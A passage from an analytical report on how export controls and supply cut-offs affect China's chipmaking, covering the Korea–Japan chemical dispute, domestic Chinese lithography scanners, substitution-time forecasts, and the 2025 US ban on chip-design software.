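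Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimated the longer-term effect using trade data from January 2017 to May 2021. They compared Japan's exports of the restricted chemicals to South Korea with its exports to other countries and its exports of other products, and found that hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea fell by 87.9% in value and 97.5% in quantity. These estimates may overstate the fall, because Japan diverted some of its exports to the United States, which raised the figures used for comparison. Still, exports to Korea dropped to almost nothing in August 2019, so there is little doubt that the effect was large. They were still well below normal in 2021.

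Japan's exports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea did not fall. Of these, Japan restricted only photoresist for EUV lithography and some kinds of polyimide. It soon began approving individual shipments, and on 20 December it allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales. *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (Shilov, 2019) notes that the other two chemicals remained restricted.

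Korean chip exports did not fall noticeably, and Makioka and Zhang find that Korean companies increased domestic production. New suppliers made up for much of the lost hydrogen fluoride. Imports from Taiwan rose from $0.4 million in June to $2.6 million in August, which replaced about 40% of the normal Japanese supply. ETNews reported in November that Chinese suppliers had also helped.

Some of the replacements may still have been Japanese. Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from the United States rose by 282% while Japanese exports to the United States rose by 95%, so Japanese chemicals may have reached Korea through America. Samsung began buying photoresist from a factory that Japan's JSR owned jointly with a research institute in Belgium, where the factory was located. Anyone planning to cut off photoresist today would have to close routes like these.

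The dispute encouraged Korea to make more of its own materials. Digital Today reported in May 2026 that local production of general-purpose materials had increased, but that the most advanced processes were again becoming dependent on Japan.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Fujian Jinhua | YMTC | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What suppliers restricted | American machines, parts and support; ASML and UMC also withdrew | American machines, parts and support | Three Japanese chemicals, which needed individual licences |
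| Stocks | Four to five months of imported materials | Some spare components | At most a few months of photoresist |
| Effect on output | Pilot line due to stop by March 2019 | Growth stalled in 2023 | No noticeable fall |
| Time to recover | Did not recover as planned | About two years | Chip exports needed none; hydrogen fluoride trade still low in 2021 |
| Help from elsewhere | Naura and local government | State money and Chinese toolmakers; some foreign tools | Suppliers in Taiwan, Belgium, the United States and China |

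Jinhua was the most vulnerable because it was still learning to make chips. Toolmakers' engineers were helping it set up its machines, and UMC was developing its process. YMTC had already done this work and could keep using what it knew. SMIC and CXMT are now in a position similar to YMTC's, so a cut-off would probably do more damage to the factories they plan to open than to the ones they already run. Even the new factories would have an advantage over Jinhua, because experienced staff could move there from the old ones.

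The number of companies that lost their suppliers also mattered. When the US government blacklisted Jinhua, other Chinese chipmakers could still buy American machines and had little reason to try Naura's. The 2022 rules affected advanced factories across China, so many more customers needed Chinese tools. China's equipment self-sufficiency nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025. Government subsidies and purchasing rules contributed, but the increase fits @lithos_graphein's argument that a broad ban creates a market for domestic substitutes.

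A broad ban also has advantages for the governments imposing it. If one company loses its supply of photoresist or pumps, it can borrow from other companies or buy through them, but an entire industry could not do that unless some supplier abroad kept selling.

Korea had alternative suppliers because Japan acted alone. YMTC lost American support but could still turn to some foreign equipment and a growing domestic industry. Jinhua came closest to facing a full coalition, since the Dutch and Taiwanese companies it relied on left along with the Americans. But Chinese toolmakers were much weaker in 2018 than they are now, so the same cut-off would probably do less harm today.

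None of these cases tested what would happen if Japan, the United States and their allies stopped supplying chemicals and parts to every advanced Chinese factory at once. Korea faced delays and a temporary shortage of one chemical. YMTC lost support for machines that could keep running for some time, whereas a factory that runs out of photoresist has to stop even if its machines still work.

### A complete cut-off of photoresist and parts

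If every foreign supplier stopped deliveries, Chinese factories would run short of photoresist within three to six months. They might qualify domestic resist for AI chips in one to two years, because Nata already has some capacity and AI chips need only a small share of the photoresist that Chinese factories use. The shortage for AI chips would therefore last between six months and a little under two years. Replacing imports for all Chinese chips could take three to six years, because domestic producers now supply only a small share of the photoresist.

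Parts would take longer to run out. YMTC's experience suggests a buffer of six months to two years and a substitution time of two to four years, so the shortage could last from zero to three and a half years. All of these figures are rough guesses, and the upper ones apply only if smugglers and foreign subsidiaries supply very little. But a photoresist cut-off would probably affect existing production sooner than a ban on servicing scanners, and China could do less to prepare for it by stockpiling.

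## Chinese-made lithography machines and their foreign components

Chinese factories may be able to qualify domestic photoresist for AI chips within a year or two, but replacing the scanners that expose it will take much longer. Domestic immersion scanners now exist in small numbers, but nobody has publicly shown that they can produce chips for sale. Some contain German lenses or Japanese parts.

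### What SMIC can print with imported scanners

The closest spacing a scanner can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on the numerical aperture of its lens, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion scanners use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of about 1.35, so they cannot print lines less than about 72 nanometres apart (2 × 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35). The transistor fins in SMIC's N+3 process are about 32 nanometres apart, so SMIC has to split each printed line into four. ASML's standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 20 nanometres by the same formula.

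An immersion scanner can make 28-nanometre chips with a single exposure per layer. With repeated patterning, the same scanner can make 7-nanometre chips and, in theory, 5-nanometre ones. These generation names no longer match the size of any feature on the chip.

The extra exposures mean SMIC needs up to 45% more scanner time per wafer, as well as more coating and etching. ASML's best immersion scanners can each expose 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. At that rate, one scanner can handle 4.1 complete 7-nanometre wafers an hour if each of AEI's 80 steps takes one exposure, but only 2.8 at the earlier maximum of 116 exposures.

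Yield falls further as chip features shrink, because SMIC has to split more layers across several exposures, and each extra exposure can spoil some chips. SMIC has been trying to make 5-nanometre chips but has apparently not reached a viable yield, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development.

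TSMC made 7-nanometre chips in 2018 by repeated patterning with immersion scanners, so the method can work commercially at that level. Two years later it used EUV for its 5-nanometre chips. In Digital Citizen's *Zeiss CEO Says China Needs EUV Tools to Compete*, Zeiss executive Rohmund argues that repeated patterning can keep China progressing for now but cannot replace EUV for long. Zeiss has an interest in this view because it makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines, but SMIC's trouble at 5 nanometres supports it.

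To replace ASML's scanners in AI chip production, a Chinese machine would have to align repeated exposures accurately enough to make 7-nanometre chips, and keep doing so for thousands of wafers. A machine that can only print 28-nanometre chips would not be enough.

### Aishengna, Yuliangsheng and SMEE

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. A Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. Two state-owned shareholders founded it in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has no website, and it has absorbed engineers from two older lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

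SMEE was founded in 2002, when the Chinese government wanted a domestic DUV machine. According to AI Futures Project, it has steadily sold only i-line machines, the oldest type, which customers mostly use for packaging. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a toolmaking executive said a client's SMEE scanner still did not work properly after a year in the factory. SMEE said in 2026 that its 28-nanometre immersion scanner was in the last stage of customer validation. That statement deserves some caution, because a shareholder announced a 28-nanometre machine in 2023 and promptly deleted the post.

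Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, is much younger but seems to be ahead. It came out of SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with reported ties to Huawei, which denies any affiliation. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's scanner since September 2025.

Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML deploys roughly 130 immersion scanners in a typical year. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five. Reuters on 29 July and Tom's Hardware in August described the deliveries as still to come. In either case, the machines are for validation at 28 nanometres and add little to chip production yet.

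In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng was to produce 12 machines by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Yuliangsheng and Aishengna share an address, and it is unclear whether the 12 include Aishengna's five. China's output for 2026 could therefore be from five to 17 machines.

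Little is known about how well the machines work, because neither company has published throughput or overlay figures. TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* says that SMIC combines Yuliangsheng's scanner with repeated patterning to reach 7 nanometres. TrendForce's account of the same Financial Times report says that engineers are still refining the scanner and testing it on simpler chips, which seems more likely at this stage. JP Morgan analysts quoted by The Straits Times pointed out that building a few scanners is different from building scanners that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

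Chinese factories used to avoid domestic scanners almost entirely. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to switch one on in its factory. Factories have since become less reluctant. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and CXMT were still trying out various kinds of domestic equipment despite significant yield losses. SMIC has bought Yuliangsheng scanners but still uses ASML's for production.

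### Zeiss lenses and Japanese parts

Yuliangsheng's scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders told the newspaper that the lenses could be obtained on China's second-hand market.

A second-hand immersion lens presumably comes from an ASML immersion scanner or from spare parts for one. If a Chinese company takes the lens out of a working scanner in China and builds a new machine around it, China gains engineering experience but no additional scanner. The supply of old lenses limits how many machines can be built this way.

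The light source is the other weak point. The Japanese company Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy, but keeping one very stable at such high power is difficult. Aishengna also imports some critical components from Japan, although most of its parts are Chinese, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). Its delays in 2026 came from local suppliers.

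Huawei is investing in Chinese replacements for foreign components. Its venture arm, Habo, has backed RSLaser, which made light sources for SMEE's older scanners and reportedly supplies the 28-nanometre one. Habo and another Huawei-backed fund have also invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a lens maker founded in 2022. TNW reports that the fund paid about $15 million for 37% of the company in 2023, which implies a value of around $40 million, a small sum for a company that hopes to replace Zeiss. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for ASML's newest EUV machine took more than 10 million working hours to develop. Immersion lenses are simpler, but Zeiss also relies on its decades of experience to make them.

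Foreign governments could cut off some of these components more easily than others. Zeiss already refuses to sell its lenses to Chinese toolmakers, so a government could only police the second-hand trade, much of which takes place inside China. Japan has more leverage because Aishengna apparently still imports Japanese parts, and the Japanese government could require licences for those exports or ban them.

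A ban on these parts would delay the machines that might replace ASML's, and so lengthen the substitution time S, but it would not affect the chips that China makes today. With a two-year delay, a later ban on ASML's sales and servicing could reduce output for up to two years longer. The parts ban would also avoid the problem @lithos_graphein describes, since factories could keep buying from ASML and would have no new reason to choose a Chinese scanner.

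Parts for five machines a year are easy to stockpile. A company could buy 50 sets now and have enough for several years of early production. Parts for 100 machines a year would be much harder to store or smuggle, so a ban would do the most damage as production grew, unless Chinese suppliers had caught up by then. Some parts of the laser also wear out, so a Chinese scanner with a Japanese laser would need Japanese replacement parts for as long as it ran.

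### Replacing 350 scanners

China has around 350 imported immersion scanners. At five a year, Chinese toolmakers would need 70 years to build as many. If they instead built five in the first year and doubled their output every year after that, they would have built 315 after six years and would pass 350 early in the seventh.

The table also shows how long it would take to build 41 scanners, the earlier estimate of how many China needs to make AI chips at its 2026 volume. Year one is 2026.

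| Yearly output | Years to build 350 | Years to build 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Five every year | 70 | 8.2 |
| Five, then 20 every year | 18.3 | 2.8 |
| Five, doubling every year | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Twelve, doubling every year | 4.9 | 2.1 |

Doubling for that long is optimistic. Output in the sixth year would be 160 machines, more than ASML deploys in a typical year. But capping annual output at ASML's 130 would only move the date from early to mid-2032. It is harder to believe that a company building five prototypes today can build 80 good machines in 2030 while its lens and laser suppliers grow just as fast.

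The calculation also assumes that a Chinese scanner is as good as one of ASML's. If it processed half as many wafers an hour, China would need 700 machines. Making them would take 140 years at a constant five a year, but if output kept doubling, the slower speed would add only one year. Buying more machines can make up for low speed but not for poor overlay, because a scanner that aligns layers inaccurately cannot print the critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip. Factories could still use such scanners for coarser layers and save their ASML machines for the critical ones.

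The fleet will also grow beyond 350. Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in each of the last two years for which estimates exist. If they wanted to keep adding 90 a year without imports, domestic toolmakers producing five or even 20 a year would never catch up. If the toolmakers' output kept doubling, they would catch up after about seven and a half years. CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so the pressure would not start immediately.

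### Extreme ultraviolet machines

China has no EUV fleet, so it would have to build one from scratch. In December 2025, Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had helped a laboratory in Shenzhen complete a prototype in early 2025. According to the text of the report on SemiWiki, the machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government aims to make chips with it by 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic.

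Much of the prototype is foreign. Its builders salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates are reverse-engineering components. Salvage would hardly provide enough parts for a production line.

Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed to foreign journalists on 29 September 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment but said it still relied on DUV, according to 凤凰网's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). Huawei published a summary of the remarks on 6 October and gave no date for the equipment.

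ASML's EUV light sources fire a laser at tiny droplets of tin, which turn into plasma and give off EUV light. Tom's Hardware describes two Chinese research groups working on light sources. One converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while commercial use requires about 5.5%. The other has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. At a sixth of the power, each exposure would take about six times as long with the same photoresist.

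Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, recently presented a third light source. It says that 90% of the components are Chinese and that it will commercialise the source between 2029 and 2031. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the source's performance is far below commercial requirements. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the US and its allies to relax export controls. Even if Langdao Silex kept to its schedule, someone would still need to build the mirrors, stages and vacuum system around the light source.

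ASML shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in commercial production until 2019. China would also have to build many copies of a working machine. If it completed one usable machine in 2030 and doubled its annual output every year, it would not reach a total of 100 until 2036.

A Chinese EUV machine would remove the option of offering ASML's as a reward. It would also make immersion scanners less important, since one EUV exposure could replace several immersion exposures on a critical layer.

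### Why the forecasts differ

AI Futures Project's June 2026 forecast is the most detailed. The table compares it with UBS's September forecast, reported by The Next Web, and with the views of @lithos_graphein and Reuters' sources.

| Forecaster | Immersion scanners | EUV machines | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | High-volume production between 2028 and 2031 | None that is viable before about 2036 | Chinese patents on light sources and lasers |
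| AI Futures Project | Large-scale use at 7 nanometres between 2032 and 2038 | Large-scale use at 5 nanometres between 2037 and 2044 | How long ASML and the wider industry took |
| @lithos_graphein | The models now banned for export will not arrive by 2030 | No date | Even Nikon cannot get its scanners into advanced factories |
| Reuters' sources on the EUV project | No date | Chips by 2030, two years after the official target | A prototype that produces EUV light |

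AI Futures Project calculates its dates in two ways. The first is based on how long the whole industry took to reach 7-nanometre production. TSMC reached it in 2018, 30 years after the first DUV research machine in 1988. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Counting from ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991, the industry took 27 years. Adding 27 years to SMEE's first comparable machine in 2011 gives 2038.

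The second method matches Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to build the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC began making such chips three years after that. If China takes as long, it would build a comparable machine in 2033 and start making 7-nanometre chips with it in 2036. For EUV, this method gives dates between 2037 and 2039, and the industry-wide method between 2038 and 2044.

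Both methods use ASML's history as their guide, but China might be faster. ASML had little reason to reach 7 nanometres before its customers wanted such chips, whereas China wants them now. China's engineers also know which approaches worked, so they can skip, for instance, the time ASML spent on xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it switched to tin. AI Futures Project adds state funding, espionage and AI tools to the reasons. On the other hand, China's toolmakers have weaker partners in both optics and fault-finding. ASML could work with Zeiss, already a world leader in optics, and with TSMC, whose engineers were very good at finding out whether a fault came from the scanner or from another step.

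UBS's forecast for immersion scanners is probably about a simpler machine, which would explain why it looks much more optimistic than AI Futures Project's. UBS puts Chinese lithography at about the level ASML had reached in 2004, the year ASML shipped its first immersion scanner. ASML introduced the NXT:1950i, a good machine for 28-nanometre chips, four or five years later, and a similar pace in China would fit the slower end of UBS's range. ASML took 11 years from 2004 to reach the NXT:1980Di. At that pace, China would have an equivalent in 2037, near the end of AI Futures Project's range. The two forecasts are compatible if China can mass-produce scanners for 28-nanometre chips around 2030 but needs several more years to reach 7 nanometres.

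Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic, and predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. "Pre-commercial" can describe a wide range of development, since ASML's own EUV machines were arguably at that stage from 2006 to 2019.

@lithos_graphein's claim covers only the scanners that China is not allowed to buy, which are better than the NXT:1980i that SMIC can use for 7-nanometre chips. @lithos_graphein also assumes that ASML keeps selling its permitted models, so the claim is little help in estimating how long substitution would take after a complete cut-off.

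The comparison with Nikon has a weakness too, because Beijing can order SMIC to use Aishengna's scanners. But experience still has to come from running the machines in production. TrendForce (2025) identified ASML's supply chain and three decades of data from high-volume factories as the main barrier to copying EUV, which agrees with @lithos_graphein about where the difficulty lies.

### Estimated substitution time

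China will probably need five to ten years from the end of 2026 to replace ASML's immersion scanners in AI chip production at its current volume. It would take about five years if Chinese scanners pass validation at 28 nanometres in 2027 and can handle 7 nanometres by about 2030, and if factories have about 40 of them running a year later. The ten-year estimate matches the later of AI Futures Project's two dates based on Yuliangsheng's prototype.

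Replacing the whole fleet might take 7 to 15 years, and large-scale EUV production is probably 10 to 18 years away. Both would take longer than adapting to a servicing ban, because Chinese technicians can also do repairs in place of ASML's engineers.

A ban on ASML's sales would probably bring the first range closer to five years, because SMIC would have to use Chinese scanners and help improve them. A ban on Japanese components could push it towards ten years.

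## Design software and skilled engineers

Design software and engineering skill can be reused, whereas a toolmaker needs a new lens and laser for every scanner it builds. A cut-off therefore mainly affects what would have come later, such as licence renewals, new software versions, visits and recruits.

### From an idea to a finished design

A leading chip has 50 to 200 billion transistors, far too many to arrange by hand. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026) estimate in *EDA Market Primer* that designing such a chip takes 12 to 24 months, even with electronic design automation (EDA) software.

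Engineers first describe the chip's functions in a language that resembles computer code. Synthesis software translates the description into standard circuit blocks from the factory's library. Place-and-route software then positions the blocks and connects them with billions of wires, which takes dozens of attempts over two to three months. Sign-off software calculates whether signals will arrive on time and whether every part of the chip will get enough power. Finally, physical verification software checks the layout against the factory's rules, which number more than 25,000 for a 3-nanometre process.

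Functional verification, or checking that the chip will do what its designers intended, takes about 65% of the design time. Engineers simulate the chip on ordinary computers and on emulators, large machines that imitate a chip before it exists. A top AI chip needs six to twelve months of emulation. Correcting a mistake after manufacturing has begun costs $50 million to $100 million at the leading edge and delays the product by six to twelve months.

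Once a design is finished, the factory can keep making the chip without repeating these steps. SMIC could produce the Ascend 950 for years without Huawei using design software again, although SMIC needs related software to prepare masks and trace defects. A software ban therefore holds back future chips much more than current ones.

### Design kits and licence keys

A factory describes its process to chip designers in a process design kit (PDK), a set of files on how its transistors behave, which circuit blocks it offers and what layouts it can print. Kundojjala and colleagues report that factories start developing these kits with EDA suppliers about two years before production. Factories also insist on particular tools for the final checks, especially Siemens's Calibre. A designer who replaces one tool has to repeat all the later steps, so few change tools mid-project.

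In China these ties could protect Chinese suppliers. SMIC controls the design kit for its N+3 process, and Beijing could have SMIC support Chinese tools first. Empyrean (华大九天), China's leading EDA supplier, says its software already covers everything from developing a kit to sending a design to the factory.

Licences also tie EDA customers to their suppliers. Customers used to buy a permanent copy of the software and pay 15% to 20% of its price each year for updates, which they could skip when money was short. Most now rent the software and lose access if they stop paying. According to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), Synopsys's contracts last two to three and a half years, and the company issues a new licence key each year. TrendForce also relays a claim by the Chinese website Mydrivers that customers could still use the tools after their contracts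 end. That contradicts Kundojjala and colleagues, whose account is more plausible for rented software.

If a government barred Synopsys from issuing new licence keys, its Chinese customers could keep using its software for up to 12 months, or six on average if their renewal dates are spread evenly over the year. If Synopsys were allowed to honour existing contracts, the average would be between 12 and 21 months, and a customer who had just signed could continue for three and a half years.

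A country determined to break a compute limit could also have programmers remove the licence check from its copy of the design software. The copy would then work for as long as the computers did, but Synopsys would no longer correct its errors or adapt it to new manufacturing processes. Removing the check wouldn't help with tools that customers rent through a cloud service, because the supplier can close the account immediately.

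### The ban of May to July 2025

In May 2025 the US Department of Commerce ordered the three largest EDA suppliers to stop selling to China without a licence. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Lifts Export Curbs on EDA Software to China* (2025) gives their shares of the 2024 world market as 31% for Synopsys, 30% for Cadence and 13% for Siemens EDA. The state news agency Xinhua put their combined share of the Chinese market at more than 70%, according to the Taipei Times (2025), while Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) gave 80% to 90%.

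The department used "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement only on the companies that receive them. According to Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), such letters had traditionally named particular buyers, but the department's letters covered every customer in China and Chinese military users elsewhere. They applied to software in category 3D991 of the US control list and technology in category 3E991. The government did not need to publish a rule first, so it could act with almost no warning.

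Cadence and Siemens received their letters on 23 May. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) confirmed that Siemens had restricted access to products in both categories. Synopsys received its letter six days later (Synopsys, 2025). That day, a source at a Chinese design company told Caixin that the company could no longer download Cadence's software or Calibre, but could still reach Synopsys's. A customer who heard about the first letters therefore had a few days to download whatever Synopsys would still provide.

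Synopsys then halted sales and new orders in China and closed its support website to Chinese customers, according to an internal letter described by the Taipei Times. The restrictions also applied to employees of foreign companies working at Chinese sites. Kirkland notes that copies already installed on customers' own computers were unaffected, but that suppliers could not provide updates, patches or other services for them. By mid-June Synopsys had resumed some sales of hardware and ready-made circuit designs, but not of its main EDA tools.

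The department withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, 40 days after the first letters, as part of a trade agreement. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports. Synopsys said the withdrawal took effect immediately, and Hemmelgarn said Siemens had restored full access to both categories. Yicai Global's *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs*, however, reported that the change covered only tools for 28-nanometre and older processes. Siemens is the better source on its own products, so the Yicai Global report is probably wrong or describes a different restriction. Companies on the US Entity List, including Huawei, still needed individual licences.

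The ban lasted forty days, much less than the average of six months before a licence key expires, so it did not show how Chinese designers would manage without American tools. But Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, later said it had disrupted the start of new designs in China and cost the company deals, according to Reuters. Synopsys's shares fell by nearly 18.5% after it reported the quarter's results, though trouble at a large factory customer also contributed.

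### What the ban did for Chinese suppliers

Investors expected the ban to benefit Chinese EDA companies, whose shares rose as soon as it became known, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. The Wire China reported that the temporary ban had helped domestic developers. Empyrean's accounts show little sign of this. Its 2025 revenue rose 8.4% to 1.325 billion yuan, but its profit fell by 44%, according to Quartr's *Empyrean Technology (301269) H2 2025 earnings summary*.

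Empyrean's growth slowed after the ban. TrendForce reported that the company had revenue of 502 million yuan in the first half of 2025, 13% more than a year earlier. That leaves 823 million of the year's revenue for the second half, only about 6% more than in the second half of 2024. Revenue from technical services rose by 75% over the year, so the rest of Empyrean's business, which is mostly software, grew by less than 8.4%.

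Kundojjala and colleagues report that Synopsys's Chinese revenue fell by 22% in fiscal 2025, excluding Ansys, a simulation company it bought that year. Synopsys's managers said "the companies we cannot sell to are looking for alternatives", usually Chinese ones. But Cadence's Chinese business grew faster than the company had predicted. If the ban had convinced Chinese designers that American software was too risky, Cadence should have lost business too.

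The ban may have been too brief to change what designers buy, especially since most had unexpired contracts. It may have done more to persuade Beijing and investors to fund alternatives. In *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*, 吴 and 胡 (2025) of the broker Galaxy Securities forecast that China's EDA market would grow by 20% in 2026, to 22.2 billion yuan. If Empyrean keeps growing at less than half that rate, it will lose market share at home.

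### Chinese tools in late 2026

Chinese suppliers cover some design steps much better than others. The table lists the market leaders named by Kundojjala and colleagues, the most advanced process for which a factory has certified each of Empyrean's tools, and other recent Chinese projects.

| Design step | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Synopsys, about 85% | Empyrean is buying a specialist, Easy-Logic |
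| Place and route | Synopsys and Cadence | Empyrean is trying to fill a gap through acquisitions |
| Functional simulation and emulation | Synopsys and Cadence, at least 85% | Empyrean has invested in S2C |
| Transistor-level circuit simulation | Cadence leads in analogue design | Empyrean's ALPS, certified at 4 nm |
| Resistance and capacitance of wires | Synopsys | Phlexing's GloryEX |
| Power integrity | Synopsys | Empyrean's Patron, certified at 14 nm; Phlexing's GloryBolt |
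| Physical verification | Siemens, over 85% | Empyrean's Argus, certified at 28 nm |

Chinese design software is weak in the steps that turn a description of a digital chip into a layout, which matter most for an AI accelerator. *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026) describes Easy-Logic as a specialist in simplifying digital logic. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) reports that Empyrean's recent deals also targeted verification and place and route. S2C, in which Empyrean invested in December 2025, built China's first emulation system for large companies, according to TrendForce.

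Huawei has been working on the same problem for longer. In March 2023 the company and several Chinese partners completed tools for 14-nanometre and older chips, according to Caixin. On 24 November 2026 Huawei presented a chain of Chinese tools it had connected and tested on a real chip project. Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, called it the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026).

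If He is right, the Ascend 950 was probably not designed with a fully Chinese toolchain, since Huawei had to finish it earlier. Huawei may have filled the gaps with its own unpublished programs or with copies of American ones from before it was blacklisted. Either way, it has designed commercial 7-nanometre chips while cut off from American suppliers, even though the most advanced public certificate for Empyrean's physical verification tool is for 28 nanometres. Chinese designers can therefore do more than the certificates suggest.

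TrendForce reports that Chinese companies are furthest behind in tools for gate-all-around transistors, which Samsung introduced at 3 nanometres. SMIC cannot yet make chips with these transistors, so this weakness does China little harm for now. Chinese suppliers have already turned to designs that SMIC may be able to make sooner. *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) reports that Empyrean has released a verification tool for stacked chips and that researchers at Peking University have a prototype compatible with LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking logic. Analysts Cao quoted still expected Chinese suppliers to find it very hard to break the American companies' dominance. Memory makers have had a Chinese option since August 2025, when Empyrean released a complete set of tools for designing DRAM and flash chips.

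Chinese companies have much less money to develop design software. Empyrean spent 859 million yuan (about $120 million) on research and development in 2025. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Synopsys devoted 34% of its revenue to research, which would be roughly $2.4 billion, twenty times as much.

It is unclear how much that gap matters. Ethan Qi, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Caixin that EDA software is technically less difficult to develop than other chipmaking tools. Kundojjala and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete new set. They cite Mentor Graphics, the largest EDA company of the late 1980s, which tried to rewrite all its software. The new software was years late and full of bugs, and Mentor fell to third place. But a Chinese supplier doesn't need to match Synopsys for accelerator production to continue, because a chip that is 10% larger or slower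 than it could have been still adds to a country's compute.

### Whether AI shortens the work

Several Chinese companies are adding AI agents to their design tools. Empyrean says agents cut one design task from four weeks to one (PurePC, *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI*, 2026). Its competitor Xpeedic released a platform for such agents in October (界面新闻, *芯和半导体发布EDA2027版本，AI for EDA走向平台化*, 2026). Beijing's city government has a wider programme that applies AI to chip design, factories and packaging (Li, *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging*, 2026).

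These examples concern designing chips faster, and none measures how long it takes to develop an EDA tool. Faster design could still make up for weaker software. Suppose functional verification normally takes 65% of an 18-month project, and AI agents did it in a quarter of the time. The whole project would then take about nine months. The real saving would be smaller, because agents cannot make an emulator run faster.

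AI probably also helps to write the tools, since they are software. It will help less with making them accurate, because a supplier has to compare its program's predictions with manufactured chips, and each comparison can take months. American suppliers also have AI tools, and they have many more finished chips to learn from. Customers had used one of these tools, Cadence's Cerebrus, on more than 1,000 designs by early 2025. AI may therefore help China develop adequate tools sooner without closing the gap with the best ones.

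### The American rule on engineers

On 7 October 2022 the US government extended its chip controls from goods to people. Under the rule, a "US person" needs a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at a factory in China, even if none of the equipment or software is American. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. Advanced chips include logic at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with 128 or more layers. Support can mean delivering equipment, arranging its delivery, or servicing it.

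The rule's provision on US persons took effect five days later. American toolmakers began withdrawing their engineers from YMTC that month, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Americans who worked for Chinese chip companies had to leave their jobs, move to work that the rule did not cover, get a licence or give up their US-person status.

A year later the government exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in many allied countries, unless those companies have Chinese owners. An American at ASML could then help a Chinese customer again if the machine was legal to support. The rule now mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese companies, and it has never applied to Dutch, Korean or Taiwanese engineers working outside the United States. A coalition enforcing a compute limit would need similar laws in each of those countries.

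YMTC's recovery without its American engineers shows the limits of the rule even for the people it did cover.

### Former Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML staff

South Korean court cases are the most detailed evidence of how knowledge reaches Chinese factories. The largest case concerns Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process, which cost 1.6 trillion won (over $1 billion) to develop and leaked to CXMT in 2016, according to *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”* (유, 2026).

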